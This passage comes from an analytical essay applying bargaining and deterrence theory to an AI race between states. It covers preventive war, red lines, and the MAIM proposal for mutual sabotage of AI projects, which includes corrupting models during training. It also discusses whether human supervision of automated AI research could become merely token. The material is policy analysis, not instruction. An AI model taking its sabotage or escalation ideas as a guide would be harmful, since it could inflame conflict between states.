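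In one version, each player faced everyone else in the session, and the share of Hawks rose within seconds to about two-thirds, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. Players collected only about 55% of the points available because Hawks kept meeting Hawks. In the other version, the players were in two equal groups, and each player faced only the other group. No one told the players which version they were in. One group moved towards Hawk and the other towards Dove, until their shares of Hawks differed by about 60 percentage points. By the end of a period, players were collecting about 77% of the available points, but the split was very unequal.

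Peace in the two-sided version thus came from one side giving way rather than from mutual restraint. Which side gave way depended partly on history. Each period began with randomly assigned choices. When those choices clearly favoured the half that had been more hawkish at the end of the previous period, that half prevailed again about 90% of the time. When they clearly favoured the other half, each half was about equally likely to prevail. Before the division formed, hawk play rose sharply in both halves, and Oprea and colleagues suspect that short-lived vendettas were the cause.

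The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is imperfect because these students played in groups, where no individual could reward or punish another. Pairs might have done better. Still, pace alone did not produce restraint in a game where carrying out a threat to retaliate hurts the side that made it. A slow AI race therefore seems more likely to calm down if it is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game than if it is Chicken.

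### When power shifts by degrees

Repeated games leave out changes in the players' strength. In an arms race, a side that gains ground may use its new strength to demand more, so a state might fight over a small concession because it fears all the later ones.

The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) that this fear does not by itself lead to war. In his model, two states repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The more territory a state held in the previous round, the more likely it is to win a war, and the winner keeps all the territory permanently. War harms both states, and neither can commit to making no further demands.

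Fearon proved that the states never fight as long as small changes in territory produce only small changes in the odds of winning, because the demanding state can always find a demand just small enough for the other to accept.

Suppose, for example, that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, each holds half, a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of one now, and war reduces the defender's payoff by 1. Controlling everything forever is worth 10, so fighting now gives the defender 5 − 1 = 4. If it gives up one percentage point instead, it holds 49% of the territory for a round and can still fight in the next round from a slightly weaker position, which would then be worth 3.9. The total is 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9, which is also 4, so it accepts. Giving up two points would leave it with a total of only 3.9, so it would fight.

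In the next round the defender faces the same choice and again gives up one point. After about fifty rounds it has nothing left. The defender can foresee this from the start, but it would not do better by fighting at any stage.

A gradual shift can keep the peace and still ruin the weaker side. Fearon found that concessions lead to a stable balance if each territorial gain adds little to the odds of winning a war, but that the state that starts out weaker may disappear if each gain adds a lot.

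Advanced chips resemble territory in Fearon's argument in one respect. When the United States lets Nvidia sell H200 processors to Chinese buyers, it earns revenue now and adds to a rival's capability later.

The peaceful result can fail when power shifts in large jumps. In Fearon's example, a state's military odds may jump once it controls land on the far side of a mountain range or river. The defender would then have to concede either nothing or far too much. A similar problem arises if the territory can be divided only into fixed pieces, since a patient state may prefer fighting to surrendering even the smallest piece.

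### Twenty years or four

Fearon's model explains why small steps help but gives no threshold for how fast is too fast. The political scientist Robert Powell derived one in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) for rivals who know each other's strength but cannot bind themselves to future bargains. He showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could secure by fighting.

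A rising state wants its rival to leave it alone while it grows. It can offer compensation now and promise more later. But once it is strong, it will not accept less than it could win in a war, so any promise to do so is not credible. If everything it can credibly offer is worth less to the declining state than fighting today, the declining state launches a preventive attack, meant to stop its rival from becoming stronger later.

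Let *p* be the rising state's chance of victory now and *d* the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If that chance will rise by Δ in the next round and then stay put, Powell's condition for war becomes

δ(*p* + Δ) − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*).

The left side is the rise in the state's chance of victory, with the later chance discounted to the present. The right side is larger when war is more destructive. For a shift that takes years, δ becomes e^(−*rT*), where *r* measures only how heavily the states discount the future, and *p* + Δ becomes the chance of victory at date *T*. The declining state has reason to attack if the inequality holds for any date, not just the last.

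Suppose the rising state's chance of victory climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 and war destroys a fifth of the prize. The right side of the inequality is then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The table shows the highest value the left side reaches at any date.

| Yearly discount rate | Shift takes 20 years | Shift takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27: attack | 0.37: attack |
| 5% | 0.01: peace | 0.27: attack |
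| 25% | 0: peace | 0.01: peace |

At a 5% annual discount rate, the twenty-year shift is peaceful. The most threatening date is five years away, when the rising state's chance of victory will be 0.4, but discounting reduces that to 0.31 today. The rising state has plenty of time to compensate its rival, and the rival's worst losses are far off. If the same shift takes only four years, a 0.7 chance of victory is worth 0.57 today. No credible offer can make up for that, so the declining state attacks.

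The twenty-year shift at a 1% discount rate gives the same result as the four-year shift at 5%, because the outcome depends on the length of the shift multiplied by the rate. Whether a shift is slow therefore depends on how heavily the states discount the future. Two decades may be slow for a government that looks no further than the next election but fast for one that plans for generations.

Patience therefore helps rivals restrain each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When power is shifting, however, it gives a declining state more reason to strike while it can, because a patient state cares more about its future weakness. Advice to "take the long view" helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

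The amount a war would destroy matters as much as the speed of the shift. If war would destroy more than about 29% of the prize, even an overnight jump from 0.3 to 0.7 would not justify an attack in this example. A nuclear war could destroy far more than that. A strike on a few data centres might destroy much less, provided the victim did not escalate, so it might tempt a state facing a smaller shift.

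Powell also qualifies Fearon's warning about jumps. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough, because the loss from fighting happens once and the gains last forever. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) can cause war. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that means a jump of 25 percentage points. A single new AI model is unlikely to change a state's chance of winning a war that much.

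The same condition helps explain why acute crises are so dangerous. If striking first brings a large military advantage, a state that keeps talking for another day gives its rival the chance to strike first. Powell treats this as a sudden shift in power caused by the decision to keep bargaining. In a slow-moving race, one more day of talks rarely causes such a shift.

A slow race can still end in war without any shift in power. Powell describes a state that can deter its rival forever, but only at great expense, and may prefer a single attempt to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into a form of dictatorship. He thought the United States might have to consider starting a war at the best moment, though it never started one. A long race imposes costs every year, and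 these can wear down a government that never faces a sudden threat.

### Preventive attack in the AI race

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND asked whether AI might create such pressures. They set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war, applied them to the development of AGI, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion after analysing three scenarios.

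The newsletter Import AI reports that they think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the gains from being first to last. These beliefs correspond closely to the parts of Powell's condition. Growth and military advantage determine the size of the shift, and the speed of the change determines how much the future loss is discounted. If the gains from being first would soon fade, the declining state could wait for its position to recover.

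Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Powell's logic suggests why. The state with the monopoly is at the peak of its power and expects to decline as others catch up, so it has both the means to attack and a reason to do so soon. A state that is already behind may fear the future just as much but have less chance of winning.

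The analysis concerns how leaders might reason, and there are no past cases of AGI to test it against. Its main conclusion is still plausible because war between nuclear powers is so destructive. More worryingly, it implies that beliefs about AGI can create the danger before the technology exists. Import AI describes a resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become is usually wise, but it may also give them a reason to attack.

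A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers some evidence of how such beliefs affect advice. Participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it would give an advantage to the first country to build it favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's normal processes.

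Hermann expected leaders in an acute crisis to ignore normal procedure in this way. The participants in Predd and colleagues' exercise did so without an ultimatum or missiles, because they believed the race was nearly over. An exercise cannot show what a real president would do, but this one suggests that a race may start to feel like a crisis well before anyone threatens to fight.

### Would automated research make the shift sudden?

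How well all this applies to AI depends on how quickly AI could change the balance of power. Many researchers think progress could become much faster once AI does most AI research. The extreme case is an intelligence recursion, in which AI does this research fully autonomously. Each generation would help build a better one, and the time between generations might shrink.

Rendall and colleagues describe both sides of this dispute. AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. More than half of the 2,778 AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who research this prospect, think a century of progress in a decade is likely if AI companies keep expanding without an agreement to slow down.

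Sceptics mostly doubt that faster research would change the world equally fast. Ideas still have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Fearon, writing three decades after his bargaining model, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others think spies would quickly erase any lead.

The two camps are partly talking about different things. Research speed, the capability of the best model and a state's chance of winning a war are separate quantities, and Powell's condition concerns only the last. An AI system might design a better missile defence in a week, but building and testing the interceptors still takes years. Cyber weapons are an exception because a state can deploy software as soon as it works. A sudden jump in military power is therefore easier to imagine in cyber operations than in most other fields, but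 cyber operations alone probably could not decide a war between nuclear powers.

Faster research would still shorten the time available to respond to a rival. In the earlier example, cutting the expected length of the race from ten years to six months reduces the longest tolerable response lag from 4.6 years to about four months. Governments do not automatically respond faster when laboratories work faster. Automated research is therefore likely to undermine mutual restraint before it makes preventive war attractive.

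Mistaken beliefs could also cause some of the damage, because a declining state acts on the shift in power it expects. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. If Fearon is right about countermeasures, governments will be safer only if they know he is right.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes AI progress as steady and makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable for a study of how AGI might shape competition between the United States and China. But a government deciding how quickly it must be able to respond has to guess how fast AI will progress.

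A slower shift could be worse. Contributors to the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous years before AGI or in a rapid race to reach it. Kreps, who fears the ambiguous years more, argues that faster development could make relations more stable by ending the uncertainty sooner.

The models of Fearon and Powell cannot settle this, because both assume that each side knows how strong the other is. When states can hide their investment, secrecy can cause war, and a longer race gives them more time to misjudge one another. But acceleration would also give states less time to respond to a rival and make power shift faster. Kreps's argument therefore holds only if the uncertainty is more dangerous than those two effects combined, and no one has yet shown that it is.

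## No agreed point at which to stop

Rivals can respond to a breach of restraint only if they know what counts as one. The students in the laboratory games had two choices, and everyone could tell which one was cooperation. AI development is gradual, and no single step turns ordinary progress into something a rival has to stop. A government that wants to threaten its rival or make a deal with it must therefore choose one point in that development and persuade the rival that this point matters more than the ones just before and after it.

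### Why a line has to stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which included his theory of brinkmanship, Schelling also asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York City on a certain day, with no agreed place or hour. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. These choices worked because everyone expected the others to think of them too. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that stands out so clearly that rivals can settle on it without agreeing in words.

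He thought limits in war work in much the same way. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it against each other. A limit of "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" needed no explanation. Rivers and coastlines also make good limits, but a point partway along a smooth scale does not. If a state declares that it will fight over the twentieth of a hundred equal steps, its rival may wonder why it would fight over that one after putting up with nineteen.

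Salami tactics exploit this doubt. Schelling's example is a boy whose parents forbid him to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades about, and before long they are only asking him to stay where they can see him. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes states' salami tactics as limited faits accomplis, in which one side takes a small gain and leaves the other to accept it or escalate.

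### How states get round red lines

A red line is an act that a state says it will answer with force or another penalty. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) describes the established view that states win crises by signalling resolve, and draws attention to another way of winning. A state works out what its rival has threatened to fight over, then takes what it can without crossing the red line.

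In the Berlin blockade of 1948, each side found a move that the other could not block without firing first. The Soviet Union closed the land and water routes to the western part of the city but did not attack the American, British and French troops there. The Western powers then flew supplies over the blockade, and the Soviets could have stopped them only by shooting down planes.

Altman and Miller, in *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, applied the idea to states that want to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. Such a state can draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each choice gives the other side different weaknesses to exploit. The line may sit at an arbitrary point, so that a small step past it seems no worse than the step before. Its wording may be imprecise, as when Kennedy's phrase "offensive weapons" led to weeks of argument over bombers.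 It may cover only some of the routes to an end, as the Berlin blockade did. The state that drew it may also be unable to tell when a rival has crossed it.

Even a red line with none of these gaps can fail, because an adversary can ignore it. Altman and Powers (2022) made this point in *When Redlines Fail* as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, but they did not conclude that governments should stop drawing red lines.

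### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

The best evidence on how an unclear limit affects cooperation comes from experiments about climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg asked whether countries would do more to avoid a climate catastrophe if scientists could tell them where the danger began. They ran a first experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, without telling them that the game had anything to do with climate.

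Students played in groups of ten, and each group played once for real money. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 to cover possible losses. Players could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

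When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, the obvious share was 15 each, and 56% of them bought exactly that number. Eight of the ten groups reached the target. The other two each failed because a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

Barrett and Dannenberg then kept the target at 150 chips but made the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups reached the target. Cooperation collapsed when they instead fixed the loss at €15 and made players unsure where the catastrophe began, with a target anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Groups bought 77 chips on average, and only one of the ten bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

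The reason lies in what one extra chip does for the person who buys it. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so the net cost is €0.95. If the target could be any number in a range of *w* chips, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. It is worth buying only if

15/*w* ≥ 0.95, or *w* ≤ 15.8.

Above that width, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the range is 100 to 200 and everyone else buys all 20 chips. A player who leaves out the ten expensive ones saves €9.50 but raises their own chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which costs them €1.50 on average. Yet each player would finish with €10 beyond the reserve if everyone bought all their chips, compared with nothing beyond it if everyone bought only the cheap ones.

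Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line in a second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They added three narrower ranges to the two fixed-loss versions from the first study, with ten groups in each version.

| Chips the group needed | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Average chips bought | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
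|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that were not certain to escape the loss still had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. With so few groups, the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The drop from the second row to the third is too large to be due to chance, and it occurred where the formula predicted.

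Players on the wrong side of the line still made pledges. In the widest range they pledged an average of 15.8 chips each, more than the 14.7 they pledged when they knew the target, but then bought only 7.7. After the game, they said they had used their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. They still showed some restraint, as the most common purchase was ten chips, the number a player could buy cheaply. Rivals without a clear line may behave similarly, taking the easy precautions and avoiding the ones that would slow them down.

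These groups had only one chance to succeed, whereas rivals in a real race have time to learn. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Australia played a similar game over ten rounds, in groups of six. In three of the four versions, players knew at first only that their group had to contribute somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the true figure lay between $108 and $132, and others that it lay between $84 and $156. This late information improved cooperation, though not reliably, when it gave the narrower range, but not when it gave the wider one.

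### How far this applies to rivals

The climate game is a fairly good model of one danger of an AI race. If careless development could lead to a loss of control that harms everyone, rivals share an interest in staying below a threshold that nobody can locate. But governments are much less certain than the students in the laboratory, who knew that a threshold existed and what range it fell in. AI experts disagree about both.

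The size of the stakes could compensate for this. In the formula, the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If the players had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the formula would have predicted that even the range from 100 to 200 could support full cooperation. A government that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to destroy its country should therefore hold back even if it has only a vague idea of where the danger begins. But the tolerable range also shrinks as restraint requires a greater sacrifice, and a government that fears losing the race will see restraint as a large sacrifice. The range depends on the ratio of the loss to the sacrifice, and rival governments may judge that ratio very differently.

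The game is a poor model of the danger of domination because nobody in the laboratory could profit from pushing the group over the threshold. A country that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it might gain a great deal at its rival's expense. Crossing a climate threshold harms everyone who does it, but here the winner would go unpunished unless its rival retaliated.

Barrett and Dannenberg reached a similar conclusion about climate, arguing that when uncertainty is large, fear of the threshold is not enough and countries need a means of enforcement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The most prominent proposal for AI relies on sabotage instead.

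### MAIM and its red line

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power will do nothing while another seeks AI dominance. In their view, a rival's project threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it. They therefore expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and they believe this situation, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), already exists.

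The proposed penalties form a ladder that starts with espionage. The second step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out this ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

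It is harder to specify what would trigger sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* says a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. Taken literally, this puts the line wherever the most nervous rival thinks it is. The paper's more specific candidate is an intelligence recursion, which requires AI research to be fully autonomous and not merely assisted by AI. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

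Recursion is appealing as a red line. It could lead to both outcomes that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and banning it would not affect ordinary AI services. "Fully autonomous" also sounds like one of Schelling's natural limits, since it means that zero people are doing the research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours preventing the development of advanced AI altogether, doubts that the line would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line. A rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must be able to state it clearly. MIRI's main objection is that progress towards recursion is incremental. AI's help to researchers increases gradually, so a state can approach full automation without taking any single step that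 justifies an attack.

MIRI also objects that the line comes too late, because a rival would have almost no time to respond once automated researchers are at work. Moving the line earlier, to the development of models that could do such research, creates other problems. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

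In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which they say works because of seven features, starting with a clear red line. A country can live with its enemy's nuclear weapons, but it knows that it should retaliate if the enemy launches them. AI development has no equivalent of a launch. They conclude that MAIM also lacks the visibility, the ease of telling who attacked and the shared understanding that nuclear powers have. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still strike back after an attack, whether its strike would work, and whether the technology itself would stay under control.

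Their comparison is partly unfair. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM is meant to stop a capability before it exists. The closer parallel is the effort to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme themselves. But this parallel does not help them much on red lines. Wildeford and Delaney say in a footnote that building nuclear weapons is also a clear line for countries that are not supposed to have them. Altman and Miller's work suggests, though, that there are several lines to choose from, each with its own weaknesses, and Iran spent years moving between them as it enriched uranium to higher levels.

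### Can an ambiguous line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja's second and more important answer is that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, including "AGI", are too vague to be useful. For the rest, they expect governments to clarify their limits through continuing talks. If talks fail, the rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

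The power grid is a weaker example than it looks. Countries at peace with the United States have had little reason to black out its cities, so the ambiguous threat may not be why nobody has done it. Even if the threat did prevent an attack, it did not prevent preparations for one, which are what a rival would need to stop in an AI race. In 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had got into the computer networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a future conflict.

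The legal example depends on a court to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Both parties have to accept the ruling, and earlier rulings let everyone predict the next one fairly well. No court will rule on whether an AI project had become a recursion. Governments could create something like precedents through repeated sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but each act would risk escalation, and the victim might draw the wrong lesson from it.

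Still, they are right that an ambiguous line can deter, and a calculation shows when. Suppose a government thinks that its rival's line lies somewhere in the next 20 steps, with every position equally likely. It gains 1 from each step and loses 10 if it crosses the line. The first step has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the line, so the expected loss is 0.5, and the government takes it. If nothing happens, 19 positions remain, and the next step is slightly riskier. The government goes on until ten positions remain, when the expected loss from another step has risen to 1. It has a 50% chance of crossing the line before it gets there. If it had known where the line was, it could have stopped just short of it every time.

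If the penalty for crossing the line is greater than 20, the government does not take even the first step. Ambiguity then works very well because it protects the whole range instead of a single point. The threat over the power grid works this way because nuclear retaliation would be vastly worse than anything an attacker could gain from a blackout. The lower rungs of MAIM's ladder carry no such severe penalty. MIRI argues that sabotage would only delay a project, because developers can restart from a saved copy of their model. If a delay is the likely penalty and each advance is valuable, a state has good reason to keep moving through the grey area. The upper rungs would do far more harm, but states are less likely to believe that a rival would use them over a disputed step.

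The calculation also assumes that the government never doubts that the line exists. But after each step that brings no response, the government may suspect that the line is further away than it thought, or that the rival was bluffing. The expected harm from the next step would then fall instead of rising, and the government might never stop. Regular talks could prevent this by confirming that the threat still stands. That makes Hendrycks and Khoja's case for continuing dialogue stronger than their case for ambiguity.

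### Approaching full automation by degrees

AI companies have already begun to measure how much of their research AI does, so it is possible to see what an approach to recursion looks like. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, finished research tasks without human help. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would need for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

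| Time a person would need | Done without human help, March 2026 | Done without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided doubled in seven months, an average gain of a little over three percentage points a month. A rival that wanted to object would have struggled to say in which month OpenAI went too far. The rival could have set its limit at 25%, 50% or 90%, but none is a focal point in Schelling's sense. Even 100% would not amount to a recursion if people still decided what to study.

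An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Research could therefore be almost fully automated in some areas while depending heavily on people in others. Someone arguing that OpenAI was close to a recursion could cite the first figure, and OpenAI could answer with the second.

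An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), contains several other possible lines. Until June 2026 the company's agents put in less total working time than its researchers. By mid-August they were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This is one of the few crossings that OpenAI could roughly date, and the public learned of it in September. The same report announced that OpenAI had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI set this goal and also judged whether it had been met.

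These milestones do not mean that a recursion is under way. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did very little high-level planning, and researchers still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still sees humans as central to AI development.

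OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision, by March 2028. The supervision condition exposes a weakness in the proposed red line: if it covers only fully autonomous recursion, a company can stay on the permitted side by keeping a few people in charge of a system that does nearly all the work. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether those people exercise real control or merely approve what the system proposes. Zero is a natural limit for poison gas because any use breaks it, whereas this limit would apply only after every earlier step toward full autonomy had been allowed.

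### Where else to draw the line

Other lines are possible, and the main candidates differ in how sharp they are and how early they come.

| What the line limits | How sharp it is | How early it comes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or acquiring advanced chips | Sharp, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count | Years before a dangerous model | It also stops a great deal of harmless work |
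| Computing power in one data centre or training run | Fairly sharp, but the number is arbitrary | Before or during training | Better methods and work spread over many sites |
| Scores on capability tests | Precise for any one test, but tests disagree | Usually after training | The choice of test, and later improvements to the model |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Blurred | Last | Token human supervision |

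Hendrycks and colleagues recommend treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, most of them sit in large data centres, and they could report roughly where they are. This part of the plan is meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. MIRI would go further and deter the great powers themselves, by drawing lines at chip-making or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. It admits that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The United States and China also already have large numbers of chips, so there is no longer a natural limit of zero to defend.

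A limit on computing power would be more selective. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. They also suggest that chips could be made to connect only to others on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a limit that is strict enough today will be too loose in a few years. The two sides would have to keep lowering it, and each time they would argue again about where to set it.

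Capability tests come closer to what governments fear, but different measures of the same progress give very different results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared two ways of estimating how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. Estimates based on standard tests were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. A state could pick whichever measure suited it. The problem may be growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

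The clearest lines thus come early and catch much harmless activity, while the last line, closest to the danger, is blurred. This weakens threats more than deals. Few governments would believe a rival's threat to bomb a data centre for exceeding an arbitrary number of chips. Two governments could still agree on such a number, just as drivers accept a speed limit that could have been slightly higher or lower. Once both have signed, the number stands out because they agreed to it. Early lines therefore suit negotiated limits, while a threat of force is more believable near the end, when the danger is plain but little time is left to act.

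Agreed lines can work without being perfectly sharp. In the version of Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a range of 145 to 155, the safe total of 155 chips did not divide equally among ten players, but every group bought at least 148. Rivals can also use more than one line. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one. In AI, a limit on computing power could come first and trigger inspections, and stricter rules could then apply to models that pass certain tests.

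Any limit on one kind of model has to account for what developers will do with the chips it frees up. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI applied its own safety rules and restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, Astra's computing power fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the total hardly changed. A cap on the total would have prevented this shift, but it would also have stopped work on models that had raised no such concern.

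## Telling ordinary investment from escalation

Until rivals agree on a limit, each has to judge the other's steps by their apparent purpose. That was easy for Washington in October 1962, because the missiles in Cuba had no commercial use. It is much harder with a data centre, which looks about the same from outside whatever its purpose.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) is the classic account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe. Bars on a window threaten only burglars, but a navy strong enough to protect one country's trade can also cut off another's. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis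 agrees that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but points out that the Germans knew the British navy could seize their colonies and stop their trade in any quarrel.

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. An advantage for defence only eases the dilemma, while a visible difference between the weapons nearly eliminates it. A peaceful state can then buy weapons that threaten nobody, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by buying offensive ones, usually early enough for its neighbours to prepare. But many weapons serve both purposes. Tanks led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, and French tanks could have cut it off if they had been properly concentrated.

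Infrastructure is even harder to interpret. In 1903 a British army memo considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a railway, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both did, the effects would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memo favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

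Governments therefore look for steps that a peaceful state would have no reason to take. Jervis observes that a new transport link alarms rivals more when it has no commercial value. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival is bidding for dominance. A rival making such a bid would certainly build a large data centre, but an ordinary competitor would also build one 90% of the time, so seeing the data centre raises the government's estimate only to 11%. If the facility has so little commercial use that an ordinary competitor would build it only 5% of the time, the estimate rises to 69%.

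Suppose a countermeasure costs 1 and prevents a loss of 8 if the bid is real, so it is worth taking once the chance of a real bid exceeds 12.5%. The government that began at 10% does not react to the ordinary data centre. A government that began at 20% would have acted anyway, and the data centre raises its estimate only to 22%. When a purchase has a good commercial explanation, a rival's reaction depends almost entirely on what it already believed.

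Whether to respond also depends on how much a government could lose by waiting. If the possible loss were 4 instead of 8, the countermeasure would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 25%, and even the suspicious government could wait for better evidence. Jervis likewise argues that states can wait if a surprise could not ruin them. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was secure enough to wait, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People who disagree about whether a country could survive being second to build superintelligence will similarly disagree about how to treat a rival's data centres.

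### Two dimensions of dual-use technology

Almost every technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree, and states have still managed to limit many of them, so calling AI "dual-use" does little to explain why it is hard to control. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features that affect how hard a technology is to control.

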